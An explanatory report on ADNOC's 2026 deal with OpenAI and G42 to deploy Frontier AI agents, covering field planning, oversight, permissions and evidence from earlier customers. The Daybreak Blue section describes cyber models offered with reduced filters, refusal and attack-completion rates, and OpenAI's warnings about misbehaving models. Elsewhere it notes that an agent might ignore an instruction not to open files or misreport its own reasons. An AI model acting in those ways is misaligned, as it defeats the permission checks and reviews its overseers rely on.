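# ADNOC's deployment of OpenAI Frontier in oil and gas operations

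## The companies and the terms used

On 2 November 2026 the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), the American AI company OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 signed a multiyear agreement to bring AI agents into ADNOC's oil and gas business. The agents will run on OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing them that OpenAI launched in February. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, reported that the companies had not disclosed the deal's value or a rollout date.

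### ADNOC, OpenAI and G42

ADNOC belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds nearly all the oil in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The company was founded in November 1971 (TradeArabia, *ADNOC marks 55 years of progress driving UAE energy leadership*, 2026), the month before six of today's seven emirates formed the UAE. Its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, is also the UAE's minister of industry and advanced technology, so company and government statements about this project may come from the same person.

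ADNOC drills wells, separates gas and water from the crude, refines part of the oil, ships crude and fuels by sea, and runs trading desks that sell the cargoes. B.T.'s *Arabisk olieselskab indgår aftale med OpenAI* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, lists production, processing, refining, logistics, sales and trading as the activities the new AI tools are meant to connect.

Estimates of how much oil the UAE produces differ, and the available figures are for the whole country rather than ADNOC alone. They are close to ADNOC's own output because other emirates produce little, although foreign partners own shares in many of ADNOC's fields. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) gives two estimates for September 2026. The producers' group OPEC, using secondary sources, put UAE crude output at 3.917 million barrels a day, while the International Energy Agency expected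 4.4 million. The agency's total including condensate (a very light oil) and other liquids was 5.3 million, a record. An ADNOC spokesperson called the data wrong but did not say which figures were wrong or supply others.

The two crude oil estimates differ by almost half a million barrels a day, or about 12%. At this scale, an AI system that raised output by 1 or 2% would be a commercial success, but nobody outside the company could detect so small a gain from these estimates.

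ADNOC aims to reach a capacity of 5 million barrels a day by 2027, and might exceed it, according to MEED's *Adnoc steps up crude expansion* (2026). Capacity is the amount the wells and plants could deliver, so ADNOC can reach the target without selling more oil.

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and became widely known in 2022 with ChatGPT. Its models are general-purpose, so the same one can draft a letter, write code or read a maintenance log, but the information it needs about a particular Abu Dhabi field has to come from ADNOC's data. Before this agreement, ADNOC's agent system ENERGYai was already using OpenAI models, according to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The two companies signed the agreement in November, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was visiting the UAE. It was one of four deals with Abu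 Dhabi organisations that OpenAI announced that day.

G42 supplies the computers. It signed through a subsidiary, Inception42, and is also building OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the UAE. It has worked with ADNOC since at least 2020, when the two founded AIQ, a company that builds AI for oil and gas operations. ADNOC initially held 60% of AIQ and G42 held 40%. JPT's *ADNOC and G42 Bring Presight into AI Venture AIQ* reports that Presight, a data-analytics company within the G42 group, later received 51% of AIQ, leaving ADNOC with 49% of AIQ and 4% of Presight. ADNOC is therefore buying from a group in which it already has a financial interest.

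### Reservoir, upstream and downstream

A reservoir is underground rock that holds oil or gas in tiny pores, and it can lie kilometres below the surface. Oil reaches a well only if the pores connect and there is enough pressure to push it along. Engineers can observe very little of this directly. They have rock samples and measurements from the wells, which cover a minute fraction of the reservoir, and seismic surveys, which use reflected sound waves to map the layers between wells. They have to estimate everything else, so two competent teams can look at the same data and disagree about how much oil there is and how fast it will flow.

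The industry divides its work into upstream, which is finding and producing oil and gas, and downstream, which is refining, selling and trading them. Some companies treat pipelines and storage as a third part, midstream. An upstream engineer plans decades ahead around pressure and rock, while a downstream trader may care about which grade of crude a refinery in Asia wants next month. Yet each side's choices constrain the other's. If a field produces heavier oil than expected, the refinery makes a different mix of fuels from it, and the trader has a different cargo to sell. The November agreement aims largely to share information between the two sides before the oil leaves the ground.

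### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot replies to a message with another message. If an engineer asks one why a well's output has fallen, it will list common causes, such as a drop in reservoir pressure, water coming up in place of oil, a failing pump, or mineral scale narrowing the pipe. The list may be good, but it would be the same for any well because the chatbot has no data on this one.

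An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools and data. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a command, such as a request for last month's readings from a named sensor. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then issues another command or, when it has enough information, a final answer. The people who set up the agent decide which tools it can use and when it has to stop.

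In a hypothetical example, a well's output drops from 3,000 barrels a day to 2,200 in two weeks. When asked why, the agent looks up the sensor data. The share of water has not changed, which makes flooding less likely. Pressure has risen at the bottom of the well and fallen at the top, so the problem is probably in the pipe between them. If the reservoir were running low, pressure at the bottom would have fallen too. The agent then runs a well model, a program that calculates how much oil should flow through a pipe of a given width at given pressures. It tries narrower and narrower pipes until the calculated flow matches the measured flow. In the maintenance log, it finds that a crew removed scale from this well three years ago. It drafts a recommendation to clean the pipe again, with an estimate of how much oil output would be regained, and an engineer decides whether to send a crew.

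A human engineer could do all of these steps with four programs open. Any gain would be in the time saved and the number of wells examined.

Working through a sequence of steps also brings a risk that giving a single answer does not, because an early mistake can carry through unnoticed. If the agent fetches readings from the neighbouring well by mistake, the well model will still run and the recommendation will look just as convincing. The damage depends largely on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can only read data and write drafts can waste an engineer's time, but one that can change a valve setting can cause physical harm. For the ADNOC deployment, Stanciuc reported that human experts will remain responsible for overseeing major decisions, but this does not specify which decisions count as major.

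Diagnosing a single well is one of the less ambitious tasks oil companies want agents to do. JPT listed seismic analysis, geological modelling and real-time monitoring of plant processes among the uses ADNOC planned for ENERGYai.

### In-country inference

Developers first train a model, which takes huge amounts of computing, and then run it to answer requests. Running the trained model is called inference. An agent needs a lot of inference because each step in the example above is a separate request. Each request also includes data such as pressures, production rates and perhaps a map of the reservoir. Such data are among a state oil company's most closely held secrets.

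In-country inference means the computers that process these requests are in the UAE. Under the agreement, G42 provides them. The term refers only to where the model runs, so a model running in Abu Dhabi may have been trained in the United States. Who controls the model, whether OpenAI's staff can read the logs, and which country's courts could demand them also depend on the contract and the law. The UAE government can more easily protect data kept in the country from foreign access, but the machines are exposed to local dangers, which in 2026 have included missiles.

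### The Iran war and the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf, including some in the UAE, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to most shipping. Ehab and Choukeir (2026), in *Iran and Oman reach accord on Strait of Hormuz, Revolutionary Guards say*, put the strait's pre-war share of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas shipments at one-fifth.

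Since then the strait has alternated between partly open and nearly shut. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports five days later. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war, and World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026) reported that UAE cargoes were among those moving again by the next day. The truce broke down on 8 July. A day later tanker traffic had nearly stopped, according to Reuters' *Oil Tanker Traffic Through Hormuz at Near Standstill as Attacks Strain MoU* (2026), and the following week the United States renewed its blockade. In late August Iran's Revolutionary Guards still insisted that the strait would not reopen unless Washington accepted their conditions.

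Shipping picked up in the autumn, though the war went on. AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026), a Reuters report from the turn of the month, said that transits of the strait rose in the last week of November, while attacks and other incidents increased from four to seven. Gulf crude exports also rose, led by the UAE, but analysts at the bank ANZ still considered them weak at 12.5 million barrels a day. By then Iran had positioned ground troops along its southern coast and on islands near the strait, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Hurtles Toward 18% Monthly Loss* (2026). No settlement is in sight, and on 1 December President Trump said that Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Tehran. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose almost 5% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift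 Oil Prices* (2026).

Oil prices have swung enough to matter to anyone valuing oil still in the ground. Brent was above $110 a barrel at its October high, then fell just under 19% in November.

The UAE's output has also changed for reasons unrelated to AI. On 1 May the country left OPEC, whose members agree limits on how much they pump. By September its crude production was 15% above February's, according to OPEC figures, and 470,000 barrels a day above what its quota would have been in May. Analysts quoted by MarineLink disagree about the cause. Rahul Choudhary of the consultancy Rystad Energy said that leaving OPEC had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects thought the exit mattered less than Abu Dhabi's willingness to take risks and restart exports before its neighbours did, partly by transferring crude from ship to ship to get it beyond the strait. If specialists cannot separate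 the effects of these two large causes, comparing ADNOC's production before and after Frontier arrived will not isolate Frontier's effect, which is probably smaller.

### Kinds of evidence

At the start of December 2026, the agreement was a month old and no results from it had appeared. Information about the deployment itself is limited to announcements and OpenAI's documentation of Frontier, while corporate and state records show who owns what and who pays whom. Evidence on whether the deployment is likely to work has to come from other sources: petroleum engineering, controlled tests of agents on comparable tasks, estimates of AI's wider effects on oil output and emissions, and the AI that ADNOC already uses. The evidence on ADNOC's existing AI is the most relevant, but it comes mostly from interested parties. In *AI firm AIQ pilots new tools for oil patch* (Warner, 2026), AIQ's chief executive,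 Dennis Jol, said the war had turned the company's tools from a nice-to-have into a crucial source of real-time insight into drilling and production. Jol may be right, but AIQ was then pitching a new product to other energy companies, and ADNOC is both its largest customer and a shareholder.

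## What the agreement of 2 November 2026 says

The contract between ADNOC, OpenAI and G42 is not public. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from three short texts: an article by WAM, the UAE's state news agency, a press release from ADNOC, and a post by ADNOC on X. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries the WAM article. Webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, relays the post. The Danish newspaper B.T. got the contents of the press release through two other agencies, AFP and Ritzau. Other outlets covered the deal within a day, but they largely repeated ADNOC's account and so do little to confirm it.

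### The parties and the product

The signing took place at ADIPEC, Abu Dhabi's annual oil and gas conference, in front of the emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. G42 signed through its subsidiary Inception42. The WAM article is clear about this ownership, but ANI mistakenly called G42 the subsidiary. A parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's contract unless it has guaranteed it, so if the computing service failed, ADNOC might have a claim against Inception42 and none against G42. Whether G42 gave a guarantee is unknown.

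The coverage is also unclear about what ADNOC is getting, because "frontier" is both a product name and a common word for the most advanced AI. WAM wrote that ADNOC would be the first energy company to deploy "OpenAI's frontier technology", with a small f, and ANI's version of the X post uses nearly the same phrase. B.T. and TradeArabia's *ADNOC partners with OpenAI, G42 to advance AI across energy operations* (2026) name the Frontier platform. MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026) mixes the two, referring to an advanced platform for coordinating "frontier AI agents". Arabic has no capital letters to mark the difference, and Sky News Arabia's *أدنوك توقّع اتفاقية شراكة نوعية مع أوبن إيه آي وجي42* (2026) describes only an advanced OpenAI platform that links agents and coordinates their work.

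The product is the Frontier platform. B.T. says it is the business platform that OpenAI launched in February, and even the reports that don't name it describe a platform for connecting agents.

According to WAM, the system will use OpenAI's GPT models. B.T.'s report that ADNOC would implement it on ChatGPT is another error. ChatGPT is a chat product built on those models, which can also run inside other software, including Frontier. B.T. also reported, from the press release, that the new system will supplement ENERGYai, so ADNOC expects to run both.

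### A field plan in hours

Under the agreement, the companies will combine OpenAI's models with ADNOC's industrial data to build AI systems for different parts of the business. The first will do field master planning, which means deciding which wells and surface plants to build, where and when to build them, and at what rate to produce. EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026), summarising a second Gulf News article, says the system would use decades of ADNOC records, including data on stacked reservoirs, thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities. It would assess a project's geology, infrastructure and economics together.

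ADNOC expects the system to cut the time needed to prepare a complex development plan from months to hours. This forecast is the most specific claim in the coverage, and the only one that anybody could later check by timing the work. Stanciuc wrote that the system "could" produce a complete plan in hours, and according to *AI PARTNERSHIP* (2026), from the New York news site The Yeshiva World, ADNOC described both of the first applications as intended capabilities. None of these reports mentions a plan that the system has already produced.

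It is unclear what work the hours and the months cover. Suppose a plan now takes six months, of which engineers spend two on analysis and drafting and four on review, revision and approval. If the agents cut only the first part to an afternoon, the whole process would still take about four months. That would be a large saving, but much smaller than the one in the headline. Faster drafting could be valuable even if no plan were approved sooner, because a team could compare twenty plans instead of two. The claim also leaves out the quality of the plans, which matters because wells in the wrong place can cost far more than a few months of engineers' time.

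The announcement is fairly good evidence that the parties intend to go ahead. The chief executives of ADNOC and OpenAI attended the signing with the crown prince, and it would embarrass all of them if nothing followed. Without a price, outsiders can't tell whether ADNOC has committed to a company-wide programme or a large trial. The announcement is not evidence of how well Frontier performs, because the buyer and the sellers made the forecast themselves before there were any results.

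ADNOC had also announced a similar deal exactly a year earlier. The National's *Adnoc signs Microsoft deal to co-develop AI agents across its operations* (2025) reported an agreement to bring AI into the oil company's entire business. The second deal for agents does not show whether the first went well or left a lot undone.

To show the planning claim is true, ADNOC would have to name a field and publish how long the work took from the first data to an approved plan. It would also have to let independent engineers compare that plan with one a human team made from the same data.

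At the signing, Al Jaber, ADNOC's chief executive, said, "The next frontier of AI is not simply doing things faster," and spoke of making possible what had been out of reach. The second application comes closer to that description.

### Valuing crude underground

ADNOC wants agents to estimate what its crude is worth while it is still in the reservoir. According to EconoTimes, the agents would continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and profit margins, then evaluate how a decision would affect each stage of the business from production to trading.

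In a hypothetical case, ADNOC could choose between March and June to open a group of wells that produce heavier crude. The agents would forecast the price of heavy crude for both months, check whether a refinery had room for it and whether tankers would be free, and estimate the oil's value under each option. They would recommend June if the estimated gain over March exceeded the cost of waiting. The Yeshiva World describes this more generally as assessing how production decisions interact with market conditions.

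The coverage gives no target for this application, such as a gain in profit margin or a level of forecasting accuracy. Success would be hard to recognise even with access to ADNOC's accounts, because a large swing in the oil price would hide the effect of slightly better timing.

### Human oversight and staff training

In its post on X, ADNOC said that the platform would support its experts, "who will retain oversight of consequential decisions". ANI paraphrased this as operational authority staying with ADNOC's personnel, which is a stronger promise because it means that people make the decisions. Oversight may only mean that they review decisions the software has already made, or monitor it and step in when something looks wrong.

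"Consequential" is just as vague. Approving a plan for a whole field must count. A 1% change in the flow from one well probably would not, but if an agent made the same change at a thousand wells, the combined effect could matter more than many of the decisions that go to a manager.

On the same day, the Abu Dhabi government gave more precise details about a different OpenAI system, which helps officials check whether applications comply with regulations. WAM reported that each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and that officials oversee the final decision and remain accountable for it. Coverage of ADNOC's agreement doesn't mention traceability or accountability, though the contract may include similar terms.

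The quality of the oversight will depend partly on the staff. Stanciuc reported that the agreement includes training for ADNOC employees, but did not say how many people would take part or what they would learn. According to EconoTimes, more than 40,000 employees already have ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot, so many will be used to asking an AI model questions. Reviewing an agent's field plan is a different skill, which a course on writing prompts would not teach. The engineer has to find out which data the agent used, which calculations it ran and where an early mistake might have affected later steps.

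### Daybreak Blue

The agreement also covers cybersecurity, through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI normally uses filters to screen requests to its models about hacking. Attackers and defenders often ask the same things, such as where the flaw in a piece of code is and how it could be exploited, so the filters also block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from OpenAI's models and others.

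Daybreak places fewer restrictions on approved defenders. In August 2026 OpenAI divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual filters. Daybreak Red provides models specially trained for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Blue for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work.

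Even without the filters, the general-purpose model refuses most of the riskier requests because of how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI tested requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue is therefore of little use for staging a realistic attack on a company's own systems. ADNOC would need Daybreak Red or human specialists for that, but the coverage mentions only Blue.

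OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says that water and electricity operators can use Daybreak to review legacy code, investigate suspicious activity, identify the most serious weaknesses, and develop and test fixes. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI says their teams used this help to write patches and confirm that they worked while water service continued. It did not say how many flaws the teams fixed or whether the patches had stopped any later attack.

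Oil plants have much the same problem. The software that controls pumps and valves can stay in use for decades, and an operator cannot shut down a refinery for every test. A security team at ADNOC might instead give the model a copy of the control software and ask it to look for flaws. The team could try out a patch on a spare controller and install it at the next maintenance shutdown. Working on a copy would also fit OpenAI's advice to keep these models away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, limit what they can access, and monitor what they do. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, both from people who misuse them and from the models' own misbehaviour.

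OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity checks, monitoring, usage limits and legal attestations. It has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States, but ADNOC is well funded and so probably would not qualify.

A list of unpatched flaws in a refinery's control system would be at least as sensitive as a map of a reservoir. ADNOC has said the agent platform will run on computers inside the UAE. The coverage does not make clear whether ADNOC's Daybreak requests will also stay in the country.

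### Undisclosed terms

The companies have not disclosed the price or the rollout date, and they have described the agreement only as multiyear, although OpenAI and Inception42 said that another agreement they signed at the same event would last five years. The WAM article and the press reports also contain no model versions, performance targets, data rights or liability terms. Companies seldom announce such details, so they may well be in the contract.

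The phrase "GPT models" covers products of very different ability, and ADNOC will presumably move from one to the next over several years. Each change could alter how the agents behave on tasks that ADNOC has already tested, so it matters who decides when to upgrade and who repeats the tests. A performance target would show whether ADNOC pays less if field plans take three weeks, or pays the same and has no remedy.

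Data rights may be the most valuable of the missing terms. When an ADNOC engineer corrects an agent's plan, the correction contains knowledge that took years to acquire. If OpenAI or G42 is allowed to reuse such corrections, it could sell a better planning agent to a rival producer, even if the models run inside the UAE.

Liability matters most when experts miss an agent's mistake. Suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to some multiple of the customer's fees. Under such a clause, ADNOC would bear most of the cost of a badly placed well, so it would have good reason to spend more time reviewing plans than the promise of producing them in hours implies.

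### The three other agreements

According to the WAM article, the crown prince also watched the signing of three other agreements with OpenAI that day. The Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI launched a project to turn a set of policies and regulations into a form that software can read, so that AI can help officials with routine compliance checks. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign investment company, agreed with Inception42 and OpenAI to use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risk. Inception42 and OpenAI also signed their five-year agreement to promote the use of AI in government, business and education across the UAE.

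The government project was the furthest along. Its first pilot, which deals with food imports, was already running at Abu Dhabi's agriculture and food safety authority, according to WAM.

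## How OpenAI Frontier works and what earlier customers report

When OpenAI launched Frontier on 5 February 2026, it bundled tools it already sold, including ChatGPT Enterprise and two kits for building agents, with engineers who would connect them to each customer's systems. In TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*, an OpenAI spokesperson said Frontier was not yet a generally available packaged product.

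OpenAI wanted agents to work inside the software that companies already use. An agent could run programs such as Salesforce, which holds sales and customer records, and Workday, which handles staff and payroll (Goldman, *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, 2026). OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said in Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) that most companies still had no simple way to put agents to work inside the business.

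In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, an engineer asks an agent to compare two schedules for drilling eight wells. Under schedule A, one rig drills the wells one after another, taking 40 days for each, and finishes in 320 days. Under schedule B, two rigs work at the same time and finish in 160 days. Each well can produce 2,000 barrels a day from the day it is finished. The engineer wants to know how much more oil schedule B would yield in the first 320 days, and whether that justifies bringing in a second rig.

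### Connecting the company's data

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its launch post, *Introducing OpenAI Frontier*, that the platform connects data warehouses, customer-management systems, ticketing tools and internal applications so that every agent can draw on the same information. OpenAI calls the result a semantic layer, which usually means a set of shared definitions for the data in a company's databases. One database may list a well by number and another by name, and "start date" may mean the start of drilling in one and the first oil production in the other. The shared definitions let an agent match the records correctly.

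The connections use open standards. According to TechTarget, the only one OpenAI had specified at launch was the Model Context Protocol, a common format for linking AI models to tools and data. A developer writes a small program, called a connector, for each database or application. The connector gives the model a list of available functions and the information each one needs, and it passes the model's commands to the application.

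If the agent in the example can read only the drilling database, it will calculate that schedule B yields 3.52 million barrels in 320 days and schedule A yields 2.24 million, so the second rig brings forward 1.28 million barrels. But suppose the plant that separates gas and water from the crude can take only 10,000 barrels a day from these wells. Five wells would use all of that capacity, and the others would have to wait. Schedule B would then yield 2.48 million barrels and schedule A 2 million, a difference of 480,000 barrels, which may not pay for the second rig. The plant's limit is in another department's database, so the agent can get the right answer only if somebody has connected that database and the agent checks it.

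### Running the agents

Frontier's execution layer is where an agent opens files, runs code and uses other tools. OpenAI says the layer can run on the customer's own machines, in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI-hosted computers. The language model may run elsewhere. For ADNOC, G42 will provide the computers in the UAE.

To compare the schedules, the agent would write a short program that adds up production day by day, run it with the plant's limit included, and save the results in a table. A second agent could work out the rig costs at the same time. OpenAI's product page for Frontier describes agents working in parallel on complex tasks.

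Agents also keep records of earlier work, which OpenAI calls memories, and can use them in later tasks. If an engineer pointed out the plant's limit last month, a stored note could keep the agent from overlooking it again. The note could also cause a new mistake if the plant has since expanded and nobody has corrected it.

### Identity and permissions

Each agent has its own identity, much like an employee's account, with explicit permissions. According to the product page, a company can limit an agent's access to what a task requires.

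In the example, the agent may read the drilling and plant databases but not the rig contracts, which contain confidential prices. When it requests a contract, the system checks the agent's identity against the list of permissions and refuses. The agent reports that it cannot finish the cost comparison, and someone in the contracts department either grants temporary access or supplies a single figure. Ordinary software outside the language model has to perform the check for it to be dependable, because the model might not follow an instruction not to open contracts.

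The process ends with a second check. The agent can save a draft recommendation but has no permission to change the live drilling schedule. A drilling manager reads the draft, asks where the plant's limit came from, and approves or rejects the change.

This approval step is an assumption. OpenAI's launch post and product page describe permissions, guardrails and logs, but not a point at which a person has to approve an action. To keep its promise that its experts will oversee consequential decisions, ADNOC would have to decide where to require approval.

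OpenAI says on its product page that agents' actions are visible and auditable, with detailed logs. A reviewer may need these logs to reconstruct the work months later. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said most electric utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Wilden reported that outputs nobody can audit were holding back wider use. A good log would show what an agent read and did, and could confirm, for instance, that it never opened the plant's database. The agent's reasons may be harder to recover, since a model's explanation of its own choice can be wrong.

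OpenAI also says the platform aligns with several security standards, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001. These cover how a supplier protects data and manages its systems, but not whether an agent recommends the right schedule.

### Evaluating the work

Frontier includes tools for measuring and improving agents' performance, but OpenAI has published little about how they work. An evaluation is usually a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. For drilling schedules, ADNOC might collect 50 past comparisons, have experienced engineers agree on the correct result for each, and run the agent on all of them. If it overlooked plant limits in eight cases, the team could rewrite the agent's instructions, add a connector or require a check, and then repeat the test.

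When OpenAI says agents learn from experience, it could mean this kind of adjustment, the stored memories, or further training of the model itself. The difference matters to customers with secret data because they can inspect and delete stored memories but can't easily remove information from a model after training.

### OpenAI's engineers

OpenAI sends "forward deployed engineers" to help a customer's staff design the system, set up its controls and get agents into regular use. At launch, the spokesperson told TechTarget that these engineers would probably have to do custom work to connect Frontier to each customer's infrastructure. Customers are therefore buying a good deal of consultancy along with the software.

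OpenAI has since added to this workforce. On 23 February it formed the Frontier Alliance with BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini to pair its engineers with their consultants, Reuters' *OpenAI Pushes Forward-Deployed AI Engineers in Tieups with Consulting Giants* (2026) reported. By August it had set up a separate business, The OpenAI Deployment Company, and agreed to buy the firm Tomoro, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*. The product page now lists the engineers as coming from the Deployment Company. OpenAI and ADNOC have not announced how many engineers will work on the oil project.

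The engineers also tell OpenAI's researchers what the models do badly. This gives a customer some influence over future models and OpenAI a detailed view of the customer's work.

### Results at HP and other companies

HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first companies to adopt Frontier. BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile had already piloted its approach. In its accounts of the platform, OpenAI links figures to only one of these nine companies by name, HP. State Farm's chief digital information officer, Joe Park, said in the launch post that the partnership was speeding up the insurer's AI work, but gave no measurements. The post reports no results for Oracle or Uber.

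HP began testing Frontier in February, and OpenAI (2026) published the results on 28 June in *HP Inc. launches Frontier strategic partnership with OpenAI*. The launch post gives four more results from unnamed companies. OpenAI reported no control group (a comparable team doing the same kind of work over the same period without the AI) for any of them.

| Customer | Reported result | Baseline | What OpenAI credited |
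|---|---|---|---|
| HP, one engineer | Worked through 122 pull requests in 43 projects within weeks | None | OpenAI models |
| HP, a security team | Fixed several software bugs in a day | The team's estimate of up to a month | OpenAI models |
| HP, security staff | Gained about 82 hours of capacity a week | Not given; OpenAI calls the figure a "directional estimate" | ChatGPT |
| A company that tests hardware | Found the cause of a failed test in a few minutes | About four hours | AI agents |
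| A major manufacturer | Finished production optimisation work in one day | Six weeks | AI agents |
| An investment company | Gave salespeople over 90% more time with customers | Not given | AI agents |
| A large energy producer | Raised output by up to 5% | Not given | AI agents |

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before accepting. The figure of 122 is hard to judge because OpenAI did not report how many the same engineer handled before, how large the changes were or how many later needed repair. It also describes one person, who may have been HP's most enthusiastic user. Blanchard (2026), in *HP Expands OpenAI Frontier Adoption Across the Enterprise*, attributed the 122 requests to HP engineers rather than to one engineer, which makes the result look more widespread than it does in OpenAI's account.

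The security team compared the day its work took with an estimate of up to a month without the models. People often misjudge how long a task would have taken, and "up to" a month could mean a week. HP could have tested the estimate by randomly assigning half of a batch of bugs to staff who worked without the models, then timing both groups and checking the fixes. The 82 hours saved each week equal the work of roughly two full-time employees. That is a small saving for a company of HP's size, though pilots are small by design.

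None of the three HP figures measures what Frontier adds. HP's staff could have gotten much the same help from ChatGPT or from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without a platform for managing agents. OpenAI wrote that Frontier would play a critical role in the next phase, when HP moves from pilots to a larger set of agents. It described most of that work as still to come, including self-service tools for the more than 100,000 partners on HP's online portal.

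HP's decision to continue is better evidence than the figures, because its managers know things about the pilots that outsiders do not. HP tested the platform's components, security and connections to other software for several months, according to Blanchard, and then chose to expand. Even so, Quartz (2026) described HP at the end of June as one of the first large enterprises to adopt Frontier at scale. Blanchard listed HP's ability to turn successful pilots into repeatable deployments among the things still to watch.

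The hardware-testing case is closer to oilfield work. Agents combined simulation logs, internal documents and code to find the most likely cause of a failure, much as an agent might investigate a failing well. But OpenAI reported only how quickly the agents reached an answer, not how often they were right. Its other figures are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that millions of tests had failed and that engineers spent thousands of hours a year looking for causes, but a million investigations at four hours each would take four million hours. The engineers must have investigated only a small fraction of the failures, perhaps because many had the same cause.

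The manufacturer's result is the closest to ADNOC's forecast that field planning will take hours instead of months. OpenAI did not say what the six weeks of work included, whether people still had to review the agents' plan, or whether production improved.

### The unnamed energy producer

OpenAI wrote in its launch post, nine months before ADNOC signed, that agents had helped an energy producer raise output by up to 5%, which added more than $1 billion in revenue.

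OpenAI did not say that the producer had used Frontier, and the post suggests that it probably had not. The post mentions the result while describing OpenAI's work with businesses over the past few years, before it introduces Frontier. TechTarget reported that OpenAI hoped to help Frontier's six initial customers match outcomes such as this one, which also implies that the result came before Frontier. However, OpenAI wrote that "dozens" of existing customers had piloted Frontier's approach and named only three, so the producer could have been one of the others.

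Even the type of energy is unclear, since an energy producer could be an electricity company. If output rose by the full 5% and the extra $1 billion was for a single year, the company's annual revenue had been about $20 billion. It would have been higher if the average gain was less than 5%. To earn $20 billion a year at $70 a barrel, an oil producer would have to sell almost 800,000 barrels a day, about a fifth of the UAE's crude output in September.

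The producer could conceivably be ADNOC, but this is speculation. ADNOC's ENERGYai system was designed to use OpenAI models, and JPT reported that its first operational version was due in mid-2025. The revenue figure would fit ADNOC only if the gain came from part of its business or was well below 5%.

The 5% figure is weak evidence for what ADNOC can expect. "Up to" may refer to the best site or the best month, and "helped" doesn't specify how much of the increase came from new wells, maintenance or other software. OpenAI didn't give a starting level, a time period or a description of what the agents did.

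### Whether ADNOC is the first energy company

Stanciuc attributed to ADNOC the narrow claim that it is the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier. This is plausible because none of the nine customers in the launch post is an energy company, and OpenAI, which knows who its customers are, signed the agreement. But OpenAI also benefits from the publicity and has not published a full customer list.

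Under a heading about results in critical industries, Frontier's product page lists an energy customer that predicts the effects of natural disasters and finds ways to avoid millions in losses. The customer might be a power company protecting its lines from storms. OpenAI wrote that customers were "applying AI" to such work, which could again mean its other products. If that customer used Frontier before November, ADNOC's claim is wrong.

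Most reports that described ADNOC as the first in its sector to adopt Frontier used the future tense or gave no date. Gnana (2026), in *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*, wrote that ADNOC would become the first. There is no rollout date, so ADNOC may be the first to sign but not the first to have agents at work.

The looser claim in Webindia123 and elsewhere, with a lowercase "frontier", is harder to defend. If the word refers to OpenAI's most advanced models rather than the platform, the unnamed producer may well have used them before ADNOC.

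ADNOC is also not the first oil company to use AI agents of any kind. Devon Energy, an American producer, gained more than $250 million in efficiency in 2025 by using AI agents and models for drilling, according to Energy Today. A 2025 report published by ADNOC and Microsoft found that one in five energy companies was using AI agents, according to The National. The newspaper had earlier credited ADNOC with being the first energy company to give generative AI to its whole workforce, through Microsoft's Copilot in November 2023.

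### What being first involves

If the narrow claim is right, ADNOC has no other oil company to ask how Frontier performs. HP can explain how to set permissions for a thousand agents or how much work the connections take, but it has no experience with reservoir simulators that run for hours or sensor readings that drift as equipment ages.

Much of the oilfield software will need connectors. The launch post's examples are office systems, such as customer records and support tickets, that many companies use, so one connector can serve hundreds of customers. Programs for interpreting seismic surveys or simulating reservoirs have far fewer users. ADNOC may have a head start, because JPT reported that ENERGYai would use the OSDU framework, an industry standard for organising data about wells and reservoirs. Frontier can also manage agents that a customer has built elsewhere, so ADNOC might add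 its existing agents instead of replacing them.

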